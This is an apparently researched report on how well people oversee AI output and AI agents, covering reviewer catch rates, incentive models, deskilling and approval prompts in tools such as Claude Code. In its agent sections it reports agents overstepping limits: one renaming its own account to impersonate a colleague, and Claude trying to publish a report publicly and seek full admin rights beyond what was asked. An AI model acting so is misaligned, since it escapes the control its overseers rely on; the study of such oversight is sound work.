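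| Goulas and colleagues | Marking an exercise | Mark 3 points too high | Average error after review: 1.8 points with AI label, 1.9 with colleague's | Not tested, as every mark was wrong |
| Schlicker and colleagues | Classifying heart sounds | Wrong answer in all of the last ten cases | 58% | 10–21%, from the first ten cases |
| Dratsch and colleagues, in *Augmentation or erosion?* | Rating mammograms | Wrong category in 12 of 40 cases | 20%, 25% or 46%, rising with experience | 18–20% |
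| Agarwal and colleagues | Reading chest X-rays | The program's own errors | No average change in accuracy | Not reported |
| Gaudeul and colleagues | Choosing applicants | Bias by gender and nationality | As likely to follow biased advice as fair advice | Not reported |
| Cabrera and colleagues, in Vaccaro and colleagues | Identifying birds | The AI's own errors, 27% of cases | At least 63% | At most 14% |
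| Cabrera and colleagues, in Vaccaro and colleagues | Spotting fake hotel reviews | The AI's own errors, 27% of cases | Not reported | At least 5% |
| *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* | Running X-ray experiments | Specialised agents' own errors | 12%, 12% and 26% | Not reported |

The doctors' 58 percent and the inexperienced radiologists' 20 percent don't measure the same ability, so it would be a mistake to rank these groups of reviewers by their catch rates. A heart sound was either normal or abnormal, so anyone who rejected a wrong answer automatically gave the right one, and tossing a coin for each sound would have caught about half of the program's errors. The mammogram scale has several categories, so a radiologist who rejected a wrong suggestion could still choose another wrong category.

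That person would also have overridden half of its correct answers, so a catch rate means little without the wrongful override rate. The two rates often rise together. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people checked tables of emissions data that an AI system had filled in. Those with a more negative attitude to AI corrected more of its mistakes but also changed more correct entries. They were still more accurate overall. In the first block of heart sounds, however, overriding a good program made the results worse. Before asking reviewers to be more sceptical, a manager needs to know how accurate the machine is.

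Some published figures resemble catch rates but are not percentages of the errors present. *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery* describes a study by Leon and colleagues in which surgeons rated language models' answers to 15 difficult cases, then saw experts' answers and could revise their ratings. They changed 7.6 percent of the ratings from favourable to unfavourable and 2.6 percent in the other direction, which suggests that they were too generous at first. But the 7.6 percent is a share of all ratings, including those of good answers, so it doesn't show what share of the bad answers the surgeons missed.

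### How far do laboratory results apply?

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes most discussion of human oversight for being either purely conceptual or dependent on controlled studies of artificial checking tasks. This is fair, and the most important artificial feature of these tasks is how often the machine is wrong. The share of wrong answers ranged from 10 to 100 percent in the experiments with planted errors and was 2 percent in the invented benefits office.

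Researchers have a practical reason for using high error rates in these experiments. At an error rate of 2 percent, a participant who checked 40 cases would see fewer than one error on average. Dratsch and colleagues would have needed 600 mammograms instead of 40 to show each radiologist the same number of wrong suggestions at that rate.

Experiments with frequent errors probably overstate how well reviewers would do at work, because each error gives them another chance to realise they shouldn't rely on the machine. People tend to check less carefully when a system is nearly always right. If so, the catch rate from an experiment in which half the answers are wrong will be higher than the rate in an office where one in fifty is wrong.

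Other laboratory conditions, however, make reviewers less likely to catch errors than they would be at work. The doctors in the heart-sound trial could not examine the patient or see any test results. Most participants in the experiments that Berger and colleagues reviewed never found out whether they had been right. The Greek teachers were checking an imaginary student's mark in return for a €0.50 donation to charity. Real reviewers usually have more information and more reason to care, though they may also have a long queue of files. These studies don't show which influences are stronger.

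When the heart-sound program was right only half the time, the participants improved on it despite missing many of its errors. But where errors are rare, they might do more harm than good, like the poorly performing officer in the cost calculation. An officer in the invented benefits office who caught 58 percent of errors and wrongly overrode 10 percent of correct decisions would create about eight new errors for each one corrected. This isn't a forecast, because an officer would probably override a good tool less often. But an experiment with an inaccurate program can't show that review improves the decisions of an accurate one.

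It is also unclear how harder errors would change the results. Goulas and colleagues argue that if experts leave a visible mistake uncorrected, they are even less likely to notice a subtle one. That seems plausible, but the researchers also acknowledge that a more ambiguous exercise might instead prompt teachers to think for themselves. Because the answers were already marked right or wrong, some teachers may have only glanced at the exercise.

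Records from real review points avoid these problems but have their own. For example, the 44 percent reversal rate for fraud findings that Michigan's investigators had handled can't be converted into a catch rate, because the agency was reviewing findings of fraud, which would not have included any false accusations that investigators had already dropped. In an experiment, by contrast, researchers know every error because they planted it or have an agreed answer to compare with.

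Comparisons within an experiment are more likely to apply elsewhere than the rates themselves. The 58 percent of errors that a group of doctors and students caught with heart sounds is a poor estimate of what benefits officers would catch. It is more reasonable to worry that officers, too, could override a failing tool many times without reporting that it has failed, or that showing them an uncertain score could make their decisions worse. An office can test for both with its own staff and cases.

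Asking reviewers how well they are doing is not a reliable way to find out whether they catch errors. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents that wrote software. They were much better at finding defects in some tasks than in others, but about equally confident in all of them.

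## Why do people check less well as the system improves?

People may check a reliable tool less well because they stop expecting errors, gain little from looking for them and get out of practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* concludes that better AI "can make oversight weaker rather than stronger". Even if people check less well, the final decisions could still be no worse, because a better tool leaves fewer errors to catch.

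### Rare errors

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search images for a target. People missed it 7 percent of the time when half of the images contained it, and 30 percent of the time when only 1 percent did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

One explanation is that people look less thoroughly. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, searchers look at fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there. Another is that their attention drifts. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied 60 people who searched for targets that appeared either 10 or 50 percent of the time. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute most misses of the rarer targets to mind wandering.

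In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer from about 0.3 to 1 percent, and no radiologist reported recognising a test case. Nine months later, six of the radiologists read all 100 scans, half of which showed cancer, in a session of about three hours.

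The radiologists missed 30 percent of the cancers in the clinic and 12 percent of the same cancers in the later session. All six radiologists found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those seven were not too faint to see.

The session also differed from the clinic in that the radiologists knew they were in a study and had no clinical work to do at the same time. Evans and colleagues reply that people should try harder for real patients than for a test, which would reduce misses in the clinic. Rarity is therefore the most likely main cause, but it may not explain the whole gap.

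*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted more evidence before saying one was there, so they missed more targets but usually raised fewer false alarms. At a review point, this would lower both the catch rate and the wrongful override rate. Rarity had no clear effect on how well people could tell a target from its surroundings. Professionals did not differ significantly from novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, possibly because weaker results went unpublished, so the true average effect may be smaller.

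The shift was larger in experiments where people learned after every answer whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of this feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Feedback looked promising in Berger and colleagues' comparison of human-AI experiments, but it could make checking worse for an officer whose tool is nearly always right.

Officers are partly right to want more evidence before overriding a more accurate tool. Suppose something looks odd in 60 percent of the tool's wrong stops and 5 percent of its correct ones. If half of all stops are wrong, 92 percent of the odd-looking ones are wrong, and the officer should cancel them. If only 1 percent of stops are wrong, about 11 percent of the odd-looking ones are wrong, and an officer who wants to be right as often as possible should let them stand.

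However, if a wrong stop costs £10,000 and wrongly cancelling a stop costs £1,000, as before, cancelling every odd-looking stop among 1,000 would prevent £60,000 of losses and cause about £50,000. The officer should therefore still cancel them, even though most are correct.

People also seem to adjust to how often each kind of target appears. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, Mitroff and Biggs studied a very large set of searches from a baggage-screening game. Players spotted 92 percent of the items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. An officer might likewise notice the tool's common payslip errors but miss a rare kind, such as a stop based on someone else's bank account.

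The people in these studies were searching images for objects or tumours. An officer checking for a machine's mistakes compares pay records with the tool's explanation, and can phone the claimant. Rarity plausibly affects this work too, but these experiments don't measure by how much.

### Paying someone to check

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school modelled how much an organisation would have to pay people to check an AI's output carefully. They found that the cost rises as the AI becomes more reliable, and called this the human-AI contracting paradox. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) proves a more general result that includes Bastani and Cachon's as a special case.

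In a simplified version, the tool is wrong with probability p. The officer can sign its decision unread, which takes no effort, or check it, which takes effort worth k and catches a share h of the errors. The office can't see whether the officer checked, only whether the final decision was right, and it pays a bonus R if it was.

An unread decision is right with probability 1 − p, and a checked one with probability 1 − p·(1 − h). Checking therefore raises the officer's chance of a bonus by p·h, and is worth the effort only if

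R·p·h ≥ k

The smallest bonus per caught error that makes checking worthwhile is k/(p·h), where k is the value of the effort a check takes, p is the share of decisions that are wrong, and h is the share of errors a check catches. If a check takes effort worth £2 and catches 80 percent of errors, the bonus must be at least £2.50 divided by p. If p falls to a tenth of its old value, the bonus has to be ten times as large.

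| Tool's error rate | Bonus needed | Average pay per file if unread | Average pay per file if checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | £50 | £47.50 | £49.50 |
| 0.5% | £500 | £497.50 | £499.50 |
| 0.05% | £5,000 | £4,997.50 | £4,999.50 |

Almost all of the money rewards the officer for the tool's accuracy. With an error rate of 5 percent, each check prevents an expected £400 of harm to claimants, so it is worth the £49.50 it costs the office. With an error rate of 0.5 percent, each check prevents an expected £40 of harm but would cost the office £499.50, so the office would give up on checking, even though each check takes only £2 of effort.

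The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative describes three rational responses. An organisation could rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, delay or limit the use of better AI, or prefer a less reliable system that keeps people engaged.

In the model, officers care only about money and effort, know how often the tool is wrong, and never spoil a correct decision. All files are also alike, so officers can't save effort by checking only the risky ones. Yin and colleagues let officers choose any amount of effort instead of all or nothing, but the pay under a simple bonus still has to grow at least in proportion to 1/p.

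The limits on pay matter most. In Yin and colleagues' model, pay can't be negative and depends only on whether final decisions are right. Suppose the office could instead fine the officer £500 for each wrong decision. At an error rate of 0.5 percent, an officer who signed every file without reading it would lose an average of £2.50 per file, and one who checked would lose 50p. The difference is again £2, but the office no longer has to pay a large bonus. Few people would accept such fines, though the threat of dismissal may have a similar effect.

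A reward of £500 for each confirmed correction would also be enough. Only 0.4 percent of files would earn it, so it would cost the office an average of £2 per file, but somebody would have to confirm each correction. Yin and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't cover this reward, because the reward depends on whether the tool was wrong as well as on whether the final decision was right. Their own solution is to plant errors, so that the officer's chance of a bonus no longer depends on the tool's accuracy.

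More complicated bonuses, such as a prize for a batch without errors, don't remove the problem if pay still depends only on final accuracy. But the minimum that Yin and colleagues prove for these schemes grows much more slowly as the error rate falls. For an officer who is indifferent to risk, it grows with the logarithm of 1/p, which less than doubles when p falls from 5 to 0.5 percent.

Other models of work with AI give results consistent with this. Colliard and Zhao (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers*, find that better AI can raise finance workers' pay because it makes an investment more likely to succeed even if the worker shirks. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) cites a model by Guan and colleagues in which the most accurate machine may not give the best joint result, because people change their behaviour in response to it.

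These arguments are all mathematical, so they don't show how much of reviewers' actual inattention comes from weak incentives. Money is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The chance of a bonus did not significantly improve radiologists' use of AI in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, and radiologists in Evans and colleagues' study missed more cancers when they believed the patients were real.

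### Losing attention and skill

In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge published "Ironies of Automation", a paper about controlling industrial plants. Bainbridge argued that designers automate the routine work and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than the routine work did, because something has already gone wrong, but the operator now gets less practice. People are also bad at watching for long periods when almost nothing happens. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on training.

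Later researchers studied the attention problem as complacency, which means checking a system less than its reliability justifies. In a 1993 experiment, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers do several simulated flight tasks while automation monitored the engines. The volunteers missed more of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant than when it varied. They did much better when watching the engines was their only task, so the misses came partly from how they divided their attention among several tasks.

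Trained pilots make similar mistakes. The World Economic Forum cites flight-simulator studies in which pilots erred about 55 percent of the time, even though they could have checked the information needed to catch an error.

Evidence on lost skill is more recent and less certain. Much of the debate concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen, and they used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before the system was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

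The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 examinations before the introduction (28.4 percent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 percent), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and symptoms, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower after the introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

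But this was a before-and-after comparison, and other things changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could explain the lower detection rate. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

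The results with AI switched on are consistent with this explanation. In those later months, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, also below the original 28.4 percent, though that difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload could have lowered detection rates both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues instead suggest that trials overstate how useful AI is, because exposure to AI has made the doctors in the comparison group worse at working without it.

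The number of advanced adenomas, which are more likely to become cancer, hardly changed (0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after). In a letter about the study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may have moved their attention to other parts of the examination. They say this is not always harmful, but becomes unsafe if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or misleading. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori stressed in their reply that their study could suggest hypotheses but not settle them.

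A later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss of skill. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI and 27.2 percent afterwards, a difference that could easily be chance. The seven less experienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 percent while they used AI. Their rate afterwards was 36.3 percent, but after adjustment for differences between patients, this was not clearly different from their rate before AI.

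Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that doctors may regain any lost skill after they stop using AI. The Norwegian trial did not count growths smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding those.

Neither study measured how often doctors caught the AI's errors. A doctor who finds fewer growths without AI will probably also find fewer of the growths the AI misses, but that is an inference. The evidence that AI reduces reviewers' skills is therefore weaker than the evidence that rare errors and complacency reduce their attention.

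### Does a better system leave more errors?

Suppose the benefits office makes 10,000 decisions a month. A tool with a 5 percent error rate makes 500 errors, and an officer who catches 80 percent of them leaves 100. A tool with a 0.5 percent error rate makes only 50 errors, so even if the officer catches none of them, claimants suffer half as many errors as with the first tool. The first tool would leave fewer errors only if the officer caught more than 90 percent of them.

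However, smaller improvements can make the result worse. In the simplest version of Yin and colleagues' model, if the tool's error rate falls and the bonus stays the same, the officer's catch rate falls in proportion.

| Tool's error rate | Errors in 10,000 decisions | Catch rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 80% | 100 |
| 4% | 400 | 64% | 144 |
| 2.5% | 250 | 40% | 150 |
| 1% | 100 | 16% | 84 |
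| 0.5% | 50 | 8% | 46 |

When the tool's errors fall from 500 to 250, the number that reach claimants rises by 50 percent. The office does better than it did with the original tool only if the new tool's error rate is below 1.25 percent.

The rarity of errors alone would probably do less harm. In Evans and colleagues' study, cancers were about 50 times rarer in the clinic than in the test session, but radiologists missed only 2.5 times as large a share of them. If officers' miss rate rose by the same factor, they would miss 60 of the first tool's 500 errors and 15 of the best tool's 50. Any improvement that cut the tool's errors by more than a factor of 2.5 would then leave claimants with fewer uncorrected errors.

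The World Economic Forum's claim may well be right about the share of errors that reviewers catch, but a large enough improvement in the tool still reduces the total number of errors. The claim is most worrying when a tool improves modestly and its reviewers check much less carefully.

These totals leave out the errors that the officer adds by overriding correct decisions. With the best tool, an officer who overrides 1 percent of correct decisions creates about 100 new errors, twice as many as the tool made.

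### When the remaining errors matter more

Fewer errors can still cause more harm. In the table, the best tool leaves 46 errors and the original leaves 100, so the best tool does more harm if its errors are on average more than about 2.2 times as serious. This could happen if the best tool corrects small arithmetic mistakes but still wrongly stops some families' only income.

Colonoscopy may be an example. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about a three-year Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, notes that doctors' unaided adenoma detection did not decline. But doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often in examinations without AI as in those with it. The letter suggests that AI may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study was observational, so the patients may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.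 Still, a hospital that counted only the examinations in which doctors found an adenoma would not have noticed the difference.

Errors can also be worse when they share a cause. One fault in the tool could wrongly stop payments every month to 46 people with the same type of work contract, whereas 46 unrelated mistakes would be spread across different kinds of claimant. Allan Tucker, a professor of AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, describes the worry that an unsupervised, biased system could repeat its mistakes on a massive scale.

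An organisation may also use a better tool for more decisions. If the office used the original tool for 10,000 decisions and the best one for 200,000, the tool's errors would rise from 500 to 1,000. Whether that is worse depends on how many mistakes people used to make in the other 190,000 decisions.

A reliable tool can also become unreliable, for example after a faulty update. Suppose the best tool has an error rate of 0.5 percent for eleven months, making 550 errors, and 20 percent for one month, making 2,000. If the officer still catches only 8 percent of the errors in the bad month, 1,840 wrong decisions go through, compared with 400 if the officer can still catch 80 percent.

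## Do approval prompts work for AI agents?

A benefits tool or a breast-screening program gives its reviewer one result to check, but an AI agent may ask for approval dozens of times during a task. It works in many steps, using software tools to search files, send messages and change records. Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, used to ask by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) estimates that such prompts left developers with "dozens or hundreds of important security decisions every day", often in the middle of a project.

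Harm can also come from how an agent's steps combine. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy it and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. It never copied the code or changed the account name back.

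A person who saw only the text of the message, a polite question to Alex, would have had no reason to refuse it. The mistake was clear only to someone who knew both what the agent had just done and who would receive the message. In the 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the first fault typically occurred less than a fifth of the way through, and the failure became visible only after another two-thirds of the run. Someone who checks only the final result is therefore usually checking long after the fault that caused the failure.

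### What should trigger an approval?

Some of the most specific advice is in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's technology and media regulator. IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee everything agents do at scale. It recommends that organisations choose checkpoints for human approval, such as before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and describes four levels of human involvement.

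| Level | What needs approval |
|---|---|
| Agent proposes, human operates | Every action |
| Agent and human collaborate | Significant steps, such as writing to a database or making a payment |
| Agent operates, human approves | Failures and the most serious steps, such as a database deletion or a payment over a set limit |
| Agent operates, human observes | Nothing, though someone may audit the actions afterwards |

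At the fourth level, the person is out of the loop unless they watch while the agent works and can stop it.

In May 2026, six cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US issued joint advice, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; CISA, 2026). According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agencies call for human approval of actions "where the cost of error is high". Their examples are resetting a system, sending data out of a network and deleting critical records.

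Two incidents at Anthropic illustrate why outside communication and access rights belong on such lists. In one, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to get a role with full administrative control. An automated check blocked both actions, but a rule limited to deletions and payments would have missed them.

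An organisation can require approval for particular tools instead of particular actions. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Agentic AI addendum*, the Australian government's advice to its own departments, includes approvals for the use of high-impact tools. This is easier to set up, because an organisation can list its tools in advance, but the same tool can be used for actions of very different importance. A payment tool can refund £5 or £50,000, and if every use needs approval, the reviewer will mostly see small refunds.

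A limit on the size of a payment would reduce the number of prompts, but it should apply to the total as well as to each payment. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent restored after a crash can repeat payments it has already made.

Organisations can also avoid some prompts by withholding access. In July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) recommended giving agents only the permissions they need for approved tasks and requiring human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. The agent in the simulated company did not need to rename accounts, and if it had lacked permission to do so, nobody would have had to notice the renaming and refuse it.

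The World Economic Forum's playbook for agents includes an Agent Capability and Authorization Profile, which sets out what an agent may do, in what context and under whose oversight. Wang (2026), who helped develop the profile, acknowledges in *The missing layer of AI governance is the human one* that it was not designed to show whether a person should trust a system with the decision in front of them. A profile can require that a decision on a £50,000 refund go to a manager, but the manager still has to work out whether the customer is owed the money.

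### Approving steps, approving plans and interrupting

Approving every step gives a person the most chances to stop a mistake, but usually leaves the least time to think about each step. The agent in the simulated company took 98 actions, and only two, the renaming and the message, changed anything outside the agent. A person who approved every action would have had to pick out those two from 96 others.

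A person can instead approve a plan before the agent starts. Claude Code's users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of requests for individual permissions, which suggests that they take more interest in plans. Many plan rejections probably have nothing to do with danger, because a user may just want the work done differently.

Plan approval would probably not have helped in the simulated company. A plan to ask Alex Turner for the location, copy the code and start the server would have looked sensible, and the renaming was outside the task. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, a study of developers who use software agents, found that experienced developers still treated the agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. Approving a plan gives control only if the software makes the agent follow it, or asks for approval again when the agent departs from it.

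Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, distinguishes an advisory review, where the action can go ahead despite a recorded rejection, from an effective gate, where a rejection changes what the software does next.

The third option is to let the agent work while a person watches and can interrupt. The simulated run lasted 22 minutes, so an observer would have had plenty of time to notice that the agent was stuck, but by then the account would already have had the wrong name. Interruption works best when mistakes build up slowly or are easy to undo. Interruption fails the time test when an action takes a fraction of a second and can't be undone, just as asking a controller to approve a collision-avoidance command does.

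As people gain experience with an AI agent, they seem to rely less on approving its actions and more on interrupting it. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* and Blockchain News report figures that Anthropic published in February 2026. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users.

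This could be a sensible change in how people supervise. Someone who approves each action can stop the agent by refusing, so they have less need to interrupt. But the figures don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments. Anthropic also cautions in the study, reposted by The Greek Courier as *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), that manual approval was the default, so part of the change may come from users adjusting the product to suit a preference for independence. People who dislike working with agents may also never reach 750 sessions.

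### How far do agents run alone?

*Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) analyses survey answers from people who build agents about 86 systems in production or pilot use. Of the 60 systems for which respondents reported how many steps the agent runs before a person intervenes, 68 percent ran for at most ten steps and 47 percent for fewer than five.

The researchers also interviewed 20 teams, 16 of which used a fixed sequence of stages. One agent, which prepares requests for insurers to approve medical treatment, looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is necessary, then identifies risks. An organisation that knows the stages can put a review point between any two of them, but choosing review points is much harder when the agent decides its own steps.

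The teams said they deliberately limited their agents' freedom to keep them reliable, so the study is good evidence that frequent human involvement was practical for many organisations in 2025. The survey didn't measure whether the people involved caught errors. Its sample probably leaned towards the researchers' professional networks. "Ten steps" could also mean ten searches or ten changes to a customer's account.

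The data are also from April to November 2025, and agents now work alone for longer. By mid-2026, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission prompts switched off. Programmers aren't typical users, but the figure suggests that an organisation can't assume its staff will leave prompts on if they find them annoying.

### What does 97 percent approval mean?

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. Its earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave a figure of 93 percent. Anthropic acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but takes the 97 percent as a sign that many users approve by reflex.

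The approval rate alone can't show that, for the same reason that a benefits officer's agreement rate can't. If one command in 200 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.5 percent of prompts. The rise from 93 to 97 percent could mean that the agent has improved or that users have become less careful.

Distinguishing careful users from careless ones requires knowing which commands were dangerous. To make this possible, Anthropic ran an experiment in which 1,053 paid professional testers worked on a coding task in a test environment. At one point, the researchers replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage because only the text had changed.

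Only 143 of the testers, or 13.6 percent, refused the command. This is much stronger evidence of careless approval than the 97 percent.

Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Fatigue or habit could explain the drop. The later figure may also include more careless testers, because people who click quickly get through more prompts.

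Users may do better at work than the testers did, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and knew they were in a study, though not what it was measuring. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it ran the study while deciding whether to replace manual approval with an automated check. But even if users at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss most of them.

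The automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. Testers approved 800 of the commands that the check blocked, and refused only six of the 116 that it missed, about 5 percent. Requiring approval from both the check and a tester would have raised the number of commands blocked from 937 to 943.

These catch rates don't settle how much work each method would interrupt, which depends on how many harmless commands each one refused.

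Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. An AI model classified 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their approval method and may have kept manual approval for riskier tasks.

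### Checking the finished work

A person who doesn't follow an agent's steps can still check what it produces. *Looks Fine to Me* tested this with 36 people who each supervised a coding agent on six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that made a standard set of checks fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers had told everyone that the checks covered only basic functions.

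People fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 cases where they did not fix the defect, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one.

In 65 of the 71 cases, they did some checking beyond what was required, but they usually checked the wrong thing. One program was supposed to keep a running total of a customer's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal this error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

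| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory set | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed the other two of the 28 by reading and editing the code directly. The largest drop is between the first two rows, where people reran an old example or asked the agent to "check" its own work, so a record that someone ran tests or asked follow-up questions would be poor evidence of effective review. In five cases, people had proof of the defect on their screen and didn't recognise it.

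More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents had no clear effect, so an organisation that picks overseers because they use agents a lot may be selecting for the wrong kind of experience.

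A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. When a silent defect came right after a task with failed checks, people fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The second group had only six people, so this is only a reason to investigate further.

The tasks were short, and a third of them had a silent defect, which is probably a higher share than programmers encounter at work. The success rate varied with the defect, from 8 percent for one task to 75 percent for the one about charges, so the overall 39 percent would have been different with other defects.

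### Does agent design wear reviewers down?

Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that developers design agents in ways that weaken the people who oversee them. While trying to finish a task, the user must also approve the agent's actions, judge whether they are safe and foresee their effects. The agent produces plans, reasoning and records of its tool use faster than anyone can read them. Repeated prompts lead to "approval fatigue", and long use of automation may erode the skills a reviewer needs.

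They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's ratings and approvals to train or evaluate their systems. A tired user approves a confident, simple summary more readily than a long one that lists doubts. If developers count that approval as a success, they may unintentionally make the next version of the agent produce more confident summaries with fewer doubts, which makes careful review even harder.

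The first part of the argument fits the evidence well. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands after many prompts, and the people in the coding experiment had trouble deciding what to check. The feedback loop is much less certain. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi present it as a potential problem, supported by research on chatbots that flatter their users. They don't claim that anyone has observed it when people approve agents' actions.

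The paper's summary, that "oversight degrades the overseer", also goes further than these experiments do. In the coding study, people fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, after they had seen how their first three programs performed. Practice with feedback made them better, at least within a single session, but they could still get worse over months of work in which nobody tells them what they missed.

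One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns pages for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorise one by one during a long plan. This difference shows only that adapting will be harder. Programmers who switch from approving every command to interrupting occasionally may already be adapting, though not necessarily well.

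The authors also address the objection that better explanations and records would solve the problem. They accept that these would help, but point out that users rarely read every detail and that an explanation can be wrong. An agent that wrote a paragraph to explain each of 98 actions would give its user much more to read. Better tools also can't help a reviewer who doesn't understand the work or whose manager rewards speed.

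Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi doubt that human oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making AI systems do what people want. They argue that this would depend on advances nobody has demonstrated, and that laws require oversight now. They add that agents flexible enough to serve people with conflicting needs will always fail some of them. This last point is the most persuasive, because an agent that carries out its user's wishes perfectly can still delete a file that a colleague needs.

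### Fewer prompts for more important actions

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose, among other things, that developers treat a reviewer's attention as scarce. The agent could act freely within fixed limits, and software would check anything that didn't need human judgement. The reviewer would see related changes in one batch, and the agent would have to stop for explicit approval before taking a consequential action.

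Suppose a programmer gets 200 prompts a day and spends ten seconds on each, or about 33 minutes in total, and two of the commands are dangerous. If the software showed only ten commands, including both dangerous ones, the programmer could spend more than three minutes on each in the same time. One in five of the commands shown would be dangerous instead of one in a hundred, and people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. The cost formula for review also supports showing fewer commands, because most of the other 190 would do too little harm to justify even ten seconds of review.

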